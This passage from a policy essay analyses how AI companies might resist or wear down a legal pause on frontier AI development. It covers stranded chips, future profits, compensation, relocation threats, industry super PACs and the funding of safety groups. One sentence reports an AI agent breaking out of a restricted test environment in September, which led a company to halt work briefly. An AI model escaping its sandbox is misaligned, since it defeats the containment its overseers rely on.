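If a pause began on the day the site opened, the company would have $7.2 billion of equipment to protect after two years but only $3 billion after five. The motive to lobby would be strongest early in the pause, when the public was probably also paying the most attention. A restriction that survived its first few years would face less pressure from owners of idle chips, though the public might have lost interest by then.

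Book value is only a rough guide to what a company could still earn. Chips may keep earning revenue after five years, especially if a pause delays models that need better ones. They may also become uncompetitive sooner if chip makers keep improving their products.

The motive would not fade in the same way if companies kept building. If the owner in the example bought $1.2 billion of new chips at the end of every year, the site would still be worth $6.6 billion after five years. Some of these purchases would make sense just to serve customers with existing models. But a company might also buy chips because it expected the pause to end, and it would then have more to lose if the pause continued. Existing contracts could also lead companies to keep buying chips. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion of commitments is for data-center leases that have not started, and a company that owes rent on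 a building for 30 years has reason to fill it with six successive sets of chips.

Companies may keep building despite considerable disruption. Construction already faces delays and local ballot measures against data centers. In November 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that about five gigawatts of US capacity could open a year late, but it still expected the big cloud companies to largely maintain their spending plans (EconoTimes, *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*, 2026). A binding pause would be a much bigger shock, though companies that thought it temporary might also keep building.

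### Profits from systems that do not exist yet

Equipment is probably the smaller part of what a pause would cost. Nvidia's main business is selling chips, so most of its market value rests on sales it has not made yet. It lost $176.6 billion of that value on 14 September, the day of the sell-off, according to Zheng (2026), *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股*. Less than three weeks earlier, it had gained $441.5 billion in a day after forecasting revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year. If investors thought the call for restraint had made a lasting slowdown ten percentage points more likely, and the September loss reflected that change, a slowdown that was certain would cost Nvidia nearly $1.8 trillion. Nobody knows what odds investors had in mind, and other news may have moved the shares, but the loss came from changed expectations rather than damage to equipment.

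Cloud companies also have a lot of future profit at stake. Morgan Stanley expects their spending to earn 25% to 50% a year on the capital invested. At that rate, $1 trillion of new data centers would bring in $250 billion to $500 billion a year, and a pause that blocked them for several years could cost the companies more than the value of all the chips they now own. But Stanciuc notes that the research company Gartner has warned that much of the spending may never pay off, in which case a pause could save some companies from losing money on it.

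A company could write off every chip it owned when the pause began and still want to build the next system because of the profits it expects. The premise that the industry's stake lasts as long as the pause therefore does not depend on equipment.

But companies may fight less hard for future profits than the size of those profits suggests. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud observe that interest groups seem to fight harder to avoid losses than to make gains, and after several years a forbidden product may feel less like a loss. They also describe a model by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik in which uncertainty helps keep existing policy in place. In their example, 55% of workers are in one sector and 45% in another. A reform would help the smaller sector and expand it to 60% of the workforce, so most workers would end up better off. But each worker in the larger sector has only a 15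 in 55 chance of moving, so a majority may oppose the reform.

An AI company would be just as unsure whether it would win the race after a pause ended. If it was making steady money from its existing models, it might prefer to keep the pause. A company that expected to win would want the pause to end, and so would Nvidia, which could sell chips to everyone in the race.

### Compensation, buy-outs and advance notice

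If owners fight because they stand to lose money, a government could try paying them to stop. Colgan and colleagues note that Britain's Parliament compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, whereas in the United States the two sides failed to reach a bargain, which led to civil war. For the fossil-fuel industry, they suggest governments might take over the pension debts of dying coal companies or nationalise utilities.

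Buying out the AI industry would be very expensive. The five companies' capital spending for 2026 alone approaches the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defense this fiscal year. But compensating owners for lost quasi-rents could cost much less than buying their equipment. If a training ban cut a data center's earnings from $3 billion to $2 billion a year, the government could pay the owner $1 billion a year for the remaining life of the chips and let the site keep operating. Under a cap on all compute, it could compensate owners by renting their idle chips for safety research.

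Owners may also hold out for more. Colgan and colleagues point out that polluters have an incentive to refuse a deal if they think a better one will come later. An AI company that expected the next president to end the pause would want a price that matched what it expected to gain by waiting.

A promise of compensation could even encourage companies to build data centers they know will close. Suppose a government announces a pause one year ahead and promises to buy closed data centers at their undepreciated value. A company opens a $10 billion site on the day of the announcement, earns $2 billion over the year and then sells the site to the government for $8.6 billion. Before interest, it has made $600 million. The government could avoid this by paying only for equipment ordered before a cut-off date. But companies would expect the legislation months or years ahead and could order early,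 and much of the $3 trillion they have already committed might still qualify.

Advance notice without compensation would cost taxpayers less. With two years' warning, the owner of a new $10 billion site could write off $2.8 billion before the pause began and avoid signing contracts that ran past the start date. But developers would also have two more years to train more capable models, and the deadline would give them a reason to hurry. If the danger is close, the delay and the rush could defeat the purpose of the pause.

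Compensation may also leave the opposition as strong as before. In her later book *Existential Politics*, Green argues that carbon pricing, offsets and net-zero policies all cater to the owners of fossil-fuel assets. She would rather constrain those owners and create new owners of green assets. An AI company that accepted payment for its data centers would still want the profits from the next system, and could spend the money on lobbying for permission to build it. A scheme that paid only for stranded equipment would give very little to Nvidia, whose main loss would be unsold chips.

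## Governments' dependence on AI investment and threats to relocate

AI companies can influence governments without lobbying, because governments depend on their investment. If officials expect a pause to reduce jobs, growth and tax revenue, they may drop the idea before any company objects. Political scientists call this influence structural power, and distinguish it from instrumental power, such as lobbying and campaign donations, which companies have to spend money and effort to use.

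### Influence that needs no lobbyist

The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out the idea in *Politics and Markets* (1977). As Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom observed that companies make most decisions about jobs and investment, while voters punish governments for unemployment and stagnation. A government can't order companies to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials who understand this give business a "privileged position" without needing to be bribed or pressured.

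The sociologist Fred Block described the mechanism in an essay from the same year, which Jacobin reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Officials need a healthy economy to collect taxes, borrow and stay in office. Each investor judges whether the political climate is good for profits, and Block calls the sum of these judgments business confidence. When confidence falls, so does investment, and a government can lose power even if no investor set out to remove it.

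Block thought that this veto fails in some periods. In a major war, military production matters more than private investment, and in a depression there is little investment left to lose. Governments gain new powers at such times, but once the economy recovers, business confidence matters again and officials give up some of those powers to protect it. Similarly, an AI pause that Congress passed after a stock-market crash could be easy to adopt while investment was already collapsing, but much harder to keep once companies were ready to spend again.

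### How much US growth and share value rest on AI

The five technology companies plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, equal to about 2.6% of the roughly $32 trillion US economy, though some of it will be spent abroad. How much this spending adds to growth depends on how much it rises each year. Morgan Stanley's broader estimate is about $980 billion for 2026 and another $600 billion on top of that in 2027, an increase equal to nearly 2% of the economy. Spending on imported chips and foreign sites adds nothing to US output, but even if half the increase went to them, AI investment would add almost one percentage point to growth in 2027, in an economy that usually grows by two or three percent a year.

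A pause that held spending at its 2026 level would remove that percentage point. If it halved spending, the same calculation gives a direct loss of about 0.8% of output. The loss would shrink over time as builders, engineers and power supplies moved to other uses.

A fall in share prices could do as much damage. Nvidia's one-day loss in September implies that the company was worth roughly $5 trillion. By a common rule of thumb, households cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If AI-related shares lost $10 trillion and American households owned all of them, spending would fall by $300 billion, or almost 1% of US output.

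These sums are large enough to make any president hesitate, but the amount at risk depends on the kind of pause. A training ban that let companies keep building data centers for existing models would put much less at risk than a moratorium on construction. The investment could also collapse without a pause if AI products earned less than investors expect, and the industry would then lose much of its structural power.

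### Why states are easier to threaten than Washington

Governments often pass laws that most businesses dislike. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, explain this by arguing that the structural power of business varies and is greatest where investors can easily take their money elsewhere. A company can leave a state far more easily than it can leave the country, so state governments have more to fear than the federal government. Fear of losing investment also steers officials away from some proposals without determining what they pass instead, so the details of a bill depend more on lobbying.

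The evidence comes from American welfare policy. Before 1929, no state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance, and politicians often said this was because it would handicap local companies. Six states had pension laws by 1929, but only about 1,000 people nationwide received old-age assistance. State and local spending on schools and roads rose about ninefold between 1902 and 1927, so the states did not lack money or ambition. Employers wanted a predictable system of compensation for industrial accidents, and laws creating one spread quickly.

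The Great Depression then moved the decision to Washington, and employers could no longer escape regulation by moving to another state. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, and employers failed to undo its main provisions. But the Depression also gave Democrats enormous majorities and discredited business leaders, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the change came from moving the decision to the federal government.

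### The banks that could refuse and the banks that could not

Companies can also use structural power deliberately. *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* (Culpepper and Reinke, 2014) shows this by comparing the British and US bank rescues of October 2008. Both governments wanted healthy banks to take public capital along with the failing ones, so that accepting it would not mark a bank as weak, but the healthy banks did not want the state as a shareholder.

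In the United States, the healthy banks gave in. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned that they would declare the bank short of capital. Wells Fargo made 95% of its loans to American borrowers and could not risk antagonizing American regulators. HSBC, which earned only about 20% of its profits in Britain, refused to join the British scheme and threatened to sue if the government insisted. Britain ended up owning shares in two weak banks, with a paper loss of £32 billion by 2012, while the American program made money, partly from the healthy banks.

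Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to the "outside option", which is what a company would still earn if it refused the government's terms. Lobbying does not explain it, because American banks had much more frequent access to their Treasury than British banks had to theirs. Deutsche Bank, which earned only 27% of its income in Germany, also stayed out of its government's rescue. A company with a strong outside option can also protect others that lack one. Barclays depended more on its home market than HSBC did, yet it avoided state capital by raising money in the Gulf, and Culpepper and Reinke argue that it could do so only because HSBC had refused first.

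This evidence comes from a few negotiations over a few days, and it can be read another way. Woll (2016) argues that finance has the most structural power when it stays collectively inactive, because the government then has to stabilize the economy. If so, officials might worry less about a joint threat from AI companies than about dozens of companies separately canceling orders, which would leave the government with nobody to bargain with.

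An AI developer that sells mainly to Americans would be in the position of Wells Fargo, but the design of a pause could change that. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year in the United States and $10 billion elsewhere. If a training ban leaves its existing services alone, the government can still threaten $20 billion of its income. If a cap on all computing halves its US income, the government has only $10 billion left to threaten, and the company has less reason to cooperate. This is another argument for restricting only training.

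### What an AI company would have to move

Capital is the easiest thing to move. An investor can put money into a foreign laboratory within weeks unless the government forbids it.

Changing legal domicile is also easy but achieves little. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controls the company, is a Delaware corporation (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), but California's attorney general still had authority over it because he supervises out-of-state charities that hold assets or do business in California. Similarly, registering in another country would not free a company from a pause that applied where it trained or sold models.

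Staff are harder to move. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan*, OpenAI would struggle to leave California because its researchers are concentrated in San Francisco. Those who did not want to move could join a nearby competitor. A national pause would remove that option for anyone who wanted to keep building frontier models, so some might follow the work abroad. A company might also need to move only a few hundred people, and even fewer if AI systems did more of the research.

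Companies could fly their chips abroad, but they would need buildings and electricity there to run them. Power is already scarce in the United States, which gives companies a reason to build abroad even without a pause. But GE Vernova's gas turbines are sold out until 2029, so a new site could take years unless the host country had spare electricity. Renting existing foreign data centers would be faster, though few could replace the largest American ones.

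A company that moved its training abroad could still sell to Americans over the internet, unless the pause also covered sales. The Sanders-Casar bill would cover sales, so a laboratory that left to escape the law would lose the American market for its new models.

Existing models are the easiest part of an AI business to move abroad. A company can transfer a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to another country in hours over an ordinary data connection. A company that already had a strong model could then continue developing it there without starting again.

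### OpenAI's talk of leaving Europe and California

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained to Reuters that the draft EU AI Act would over-regulate systems like his. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns* quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". His remark was conditional and about technical limits, but European politicians treated it as a threat. Dragos Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told Reuters he didn't expect the draft to be diluted soon, and the EU's industry chief, Thierry Breton, said it was not up for negotiation, as Daily Sabah reported. Within days, Altman announced that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW (2023). OpenAI stayed in Europe after the EU adopted the law in 2024.

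The threat failed in that Europe still adopted the law and the company stayed. Lawmakers changed the draft first, but for many reasons, so we can't tell from the outcome whether Altman's remark led to any concessions.

California's case is less clear. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving the state if it obstructed their plan to restructure as a for-profit company. The dispute put $19 billion of funding at risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement to the San Francisco Chronicle that it had no plans to leave. Asianet Newsable relays the Journal's report that Altman, in a later call, assured Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI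 would neither leave nor sue if he blocked the plan.

Bonta let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. In a statement to Fortune (2025), he credited his office with securing OpenAI's commitment to stay in California, along with protections for safety and for charitable assets. But the signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025) makes that commitment subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law and the nonprofit board's freedom to advance its mission, so OpenAI could still leave if its boards decided that their duties required it. The agreement also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a move.

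The memorandum also records that OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion in economic benefit a year, which is about 0.025 percent of the state's roughly $4 trillion economy. Bonta may have cared more about California's reputation as the home of AI, or about the taxes that a huge OpenAI stock-market listing would bring.

It is hard to say how much the possibility of a move affected Bonta's decision. Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) reports that the approval followed "a heavy lobbying campaign", so structural and instrumental power both favored approval. Critics told CalMatters, in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), that the for-profit company could still end up in charge of the nonprofit that supposedly controls it. But Bonta did win conditions, and the original plan to end the nonprofit's control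 had already failed.

Both episodes are weak evidence of what would happen under a pause. Europe was asking OpenAI to follow rules, and California was reviewing its corporate structure. An order to stop building its next model would give the company a much stronger reason to leave.

### A pause in one state, one country or several

If California alone banned training, companies could train their models in other states while their researchers stayed in San Francisco. Their threat to relocate would be believable because they would have to move little besides the training itself. A state could weaken that threat by regulating what companies sell to its residents, as the EU does, but it would then be regulating products more than development.

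A national pause would force companies to find computing power abroad, where the US government has some control over American chips. One US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese developer can no longer avoid the restrictions simply by renting the chips in Malaysia.

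The rule adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying users headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting by the exporter. As the rule stands, an American developer could escape a ban on training inside the United States by sending its chips to one of those countries. If it also moved its headquarters there, it would lose the exclusion and need a license. Congress could close the gap by applying the pause to American companies wherever they train, or the Bureau could require licenses for frontier training by anyone.

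Such controls depend on the administration in office. In January 2025 the Bureau published a broader rule covering both chips and model weights. It began to rescind that rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A later administration could keep a pause in law but make it easy to escape by loosening export rules.

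If several countries paused together, companies would have fewer places to go. American states tried to coordinate in a similar way before the New Deal, through model laws and agreements between states. According to Hacker and Pierson, these efforts failed because each state had its own legislature and economy, and states that hoped to attract industry, especially in the South, were very unlikely to join. A country with cheap electricity and no AI industry would have the same reason to stay out of an international pause. But the countries in the agreement could refuse to supply it with chips, and only a few countries can make the most advanced ones. The American states had no comparable way to punish states that stayed out.

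### The argument that rival countries would gain

Even if no American company relocated, a pause might let Chinese developers catch up or take the lead. That depends on how many advanced chips they can get, how much they learn from American models, and whether China's government would accept limits of its own.

People can make this argument sincerely, since officials and researchers with no shares in an AI company also worry about Chinese military power. It is also very useful to lobbyists, because it presents a company's loss as the country's loss. They don't have to show that any company is preparing to relocate, and they can keep using the argument as long as a rival is developing AI.

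A better test of sincerity is which policies a company supports when limiting a rival country would hurt its own profits. The remote-access rule limits Chinese developers but also takes some customers away from American chip makers and cloud companies. A company that opposes such rules, or seeks licenses to sell chips to China, is less convincing when it warns that a pause would help China. An agreement that verifiably bound both countries would be a harder test, since it would resolve the worry about China but not the companies' losses.

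## Whether AI companies would lobby as one

Nvidia, Anthropic and a start-up that adapts free Chinese models would each lose something different under a pause, and some companies might gain from one. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI labs publicly asked for limits on how fast AI is developed, while some of the industry's biggest investors funded a campaign against regulation. Whether this split would protect a pause depends on whether companies disagree about a long halt or only about milder rules.

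### What each group could lose or gain

The table infers each group's interests from how it makes money.

| Group | Likely loss | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leading labs | Their next models, and the growth investors have paid for | A lead that domestic rivals can't overtake, and no more bills for training |
| Trailing labs | Their chance to overtake, if all training stops | Time to catch up, if the limit stops only the leader |
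| Open-weight developers | New models, and perhaps the right to publish them | Customers who stop paying for closed models that no longer improve |
| Chip makers | Sales of new chips | Very little |
| Cloud companies | Growth in demand for computing | Higher prices for existing capacity, if construction stops |
| Venture investors | Returns from start-ups that train models or need better ones | Safety for start-ups that a new model would have made obsolete |
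| Businesses that only use AI | Better and cheaper tools | Time to adapt, and less risk that a developer takes over their market |

Even if a pause bound every lab, they might disagree about which type to support. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability test, and a rival's scores 80 and gains 10 points every six months. The leader would prefer a halt to all training, because that would preserve its 20-point lead. The rival would prefer a cap on scores at 100, which would let it catch up in a year.

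Even a preserved lead may be worth much less than it seems. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). For investors to earn 5% a year at that price, the two companies would need combined annual profits of about $100 billion. The American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, has passed $100 billion this year. Those valuations make sense only if the companies keep growing fast, which would be hard with aging models.

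Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. A regulator would struggle to stop people training a published model further, so a strict pause might also ban publication. AI companies already disagree about openness. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having been on opposite sides over China and open source all year. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban on open weights.

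Businesses that only use AI are the largest group and probably the least likely to lobby. A law firm satisfied with its current software would hardly notice that a pause had kept it from getting a better version.

### What company leaders asked for in 2026

In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development down, or halt it for a while, if that proved necessary. It had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A blogger wrote in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a pause by competitors would be convenient for Anthropic, whose billions in revenue would keep coming in.

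On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. They signed as individuals, whereas companies had signed a recent letter in favour of open weights, according to The AI Daily Brief.

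The government had interrupted both leading labs' releases by then. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. A company that faces unpredictable orders about its own products may prefer a predictable limit that also binds its competitors.

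Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further than the letter by calling for slower progress now. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

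Amodei set out possible legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators working inside the labs. It would also limit the pace of AI self-improvement and of frontier development generally. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that one proposal is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that.

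On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

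Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither proposed a long, general halt to training. But VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

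### Industry money on both sides

AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups by late September 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Much of it went to two networks of super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, aiming to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million. Other supporters included the investor Ron Conway.

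The coalition did not hold together well. OpenAI employees criticised the Brockmans' gift as an attempt to block regulation, and some said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Brockman told staff in June he had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had announced a second $25 million. OpenAI said that no outside political group represented its views. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that Conway later regretted giving money and that Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter.

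Anthropic backs the opposing network, Public First. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. Anthropic said the group would support transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It said the group would also oppose any federal law that overrode state AI laws unless Congress adopted stronger safeguards. In one New York congressional primary, the two networks together spent $21.3 million for and against the same candidate, according to figures from The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

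Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz are thus fighting over whether to regulate AI, but if Congress passed a pause, they could both lobby to repeal it. Anthropic's stated aims for the gift did not include a pause, and its chief executive opposes a general halt.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how people with very different motives can support the same rule. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to keep the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day.

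In a more recent case, from 1977, environmentalists and eastern American producers of high-sulfur coal both backed clean-air rules that led new power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke. Because these plants needed scrubbers whichever coal they burned, western coal lost much of the advantage of its lower sulfur content.

In a pause, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers might be labs with a lead to protect or cloud companies that own scarce data centers. The bootleggers' support could help a pause last, because a company that profits from a restriction can pay people to follow every proposed amendment long after the public has lost interest. But it would defend the parts that kept competitors out, which may not be the parts that reduce danger.

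David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He argues that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb but that would not work for the many small, custom models businesses use. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can gain from a rule that raises its own cost per unit if the rule raises the market price by more.

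Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. A developer with 10 million subscribers pays $2 per subscriber, while one with 100,000 pays $200. If the small developer closes and the large one can then charge each subscriber $5 more a year, the large one gains $3 per subscriber after compliance costs, or $30 million a year.

Sacks's objection is weaker if the rules cover only the most expensive models, because most start-ups would pay nothing. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones people can download and strip of safeguards. Rules that covered those models would be harder on small companies.

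A pause would keep out competitors more completely than compliance costs do. Established labs could keep selling their existing models, while a newcomer could not legally train one to match them. At the Sanders-Casar threshold, a pause would shut out even a company whose training run cost only about $10 million.

### Whether the companies mean it

A company can profit from a rule and still sincerely believe in it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei should not set the pace and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, but still grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. Yandle's account explains why a coalition succeeds, whatever its members privately believe.

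Acting against one's own interests is better evidence of sincerity than writing essays. Amodei says Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. In September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", according to a company post that Constantin quotes. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a delay of weeks is a far smaller sacrifice than a pause of years. The OpenAI employees who funded a rival to their president's super PAC are more convincing, since stricter regulation could reduce the value of their shares.

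Another test is whether a company supports limits that would make it lose its lead. Amodei's waiting period partly meets this test, because the lab with the best model gives up the most by not using it for research. Supporting a ceiling that let competitors catch up would be a harder test.

### What would change after a pause became law

Companies that wanted a pause could still help wear it down. Suppose two labs each make $4 billion a year in profit if both race and $6 billion if both slow down. If only one slows down, it makes $1 billion and the other makes $9 billion. Neither will slow down alone, so both sincerely support a law that binds them equally. Once the law is in force, however, either could raise its profit from $6 billion to $9 billion by getting an exemption for itself. If both got exemptions, each would be back to making $4 billion.

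Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree to slow down, but it generally allows them to lobby together for a law that has the same effect, or for that law's repeal.

Support would also depend on how long the pause lasted. A lab that normally produces a new generation of models every six months produces six in three years. A 90-day idle wait after each generation would reduce that to four, and a three-year halt would reduce it to none. The waiting period resembles Sunday closing, which a bar owner might welcome as a chance to take a day off without losing customers to the bar next door, while a long halt resembles Prohibition, which put legal bars out of business.

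A lab that initially liked having its lead protected could also change its mind. Suppose the lead is worth $20 billion in the first year and loses a quarter of its value each year as foreign and open-weight models improve. If the lab expects to earn $14 billion a year without a pause, it gains from the pause in the first two years. In the third year the lead is worth only $11.3 billion, so the lab would want repeal.

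Disagreement between companies might not protect a pause. The political scientist Mark Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that unity did not make American business more successful in Congress, because the issues that united companies also tended to be the ones voters followed. A joint campaign to repeal a pause would attract attention, but there might be very little if a chip maker, a cloud company and an open-weight developer each asked for a different exemption.

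Labs could also leave the lobbying to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have employees who want stricter limits and could resign or protest, as OpenAI's did over Leading the Future, if their company openly opposed a pause. Both companies could stay silent while chip makers and investors paid for the campaign, then resume training if it succeeded. Nvidia could lose more than $1 trillion of market value in a lasting slowdown, so it has enough at stake to pay for that campaign alone.

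## Whether the supporters of AI safety are really diffuse

A pause would protect everyone an AI catastrophe could harm, but most of them will never campaign for one. Those who do are a few professionals, paid largely by wealthy donors, and some volunteers. Other groups, such as unions and people who live near data centers, have concentrated interests of their own in restricting AI. Whether a pause would still have defenders in its third year depends on how long the donors keep paying and on whether these other groups want a pause or something else.

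### The organisations that campaign for limits

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause, is one of the richest groups supporting AI safety. FLI's *Finances* lists $46.2 million of spending in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5 million on staff. FLI takes no money from AI companies.

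ControlAI, which wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, is much smaller, with fewer than 15 people in 2025. Its staff brief politicians one at a time and ask them to sign a public statement. In Britain, roughly three advisers won signatures from 125 politicians in several parties in sixteen months, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment that recommends giving the group more money. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that one employee in Canada with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. In the United States, roughly one staff member briefed 18 members of Congress in five months.

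These results suggest that a tiny staff can get politicians' attention when nobody else has explained the subject to them. But signing a statement is easy for a politician and doesn't commit anyone to vote against repeal. The more than 195,000 messages that ControlAI has helped Americans send to elected officials were also easy to send, and they don't commit anyone to that vote either.

PauseAI organises protests and relies heavily on volunteers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employs the researchers who drafted the proposed international agreement on superintelligence, and its leaders wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Encode, which began as a student organisation, lobbies for narrower laws, such as transparency rules. Its staff might defend a pause if Congress passed one, but they could consider their work a success without it.

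### Patrons who pay for a diffuse interest

Olson's theory makes it hard to see why groups like these exist, since hardly any of the people they protect pay for them. The political scientist Jack Walker found much of the answer in outside funding. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), he analysed replies from 564 American membership associations concerned with national policy. Among citizen groups, which people could join whatever their occupation, 89% had received outside money to get started, compared with 34% of groups of businesses and professionals in the profit-making sector.

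Most of these citizen groups did not become self-supporting. In 1980, dues provided 77% of the average profit-sector group's revenue but only 36% of the average citizen group's. Citizen groups got another 43% from outside gifts and grants, mainly from wealthy individuals, foundations and government agencies. Two linked associations for retired people grew from 750,000 members to 13 million between 1965 and 1979 by offering insurance, travel and discounts, but few other groups could do the same. Insurance commissions and direct services brought in only about 1% of the average citizen group's revenue.

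A patron is like the donor in Olson's "privileged" group, who cares enough about a cause to pay for it alone. But Walker could survey only groups that still existed, so we can't tell from his figures how many causes never found a patron. He wrote that most of the groups that grew out of the protests of the 1960s without finding a patron had disappeared by 1983.

Even a popular group could collapse when its patron stopped funding it. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical campus movement, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but its main income was grants from the United Auto Workers. When the movement became too extreme for the union, the union ended the grants, and the movement's central organisation fell apart almost immediately.

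FLI is better protected. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that it later sold for around $500 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. Buterin says he is no longer closely aligned with the institute, partly because it has turned towards political advocacy on AI. But the gift was unconditional, and he has no say in how FLI spends it. At the 2025 rate of spending, $500 million would last almost eleven years, though FLI has already used some of it. An endowment like this could keep paying staff to defend a pause after the public and the donor had lost interest.

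### Donors whose money comes from AI

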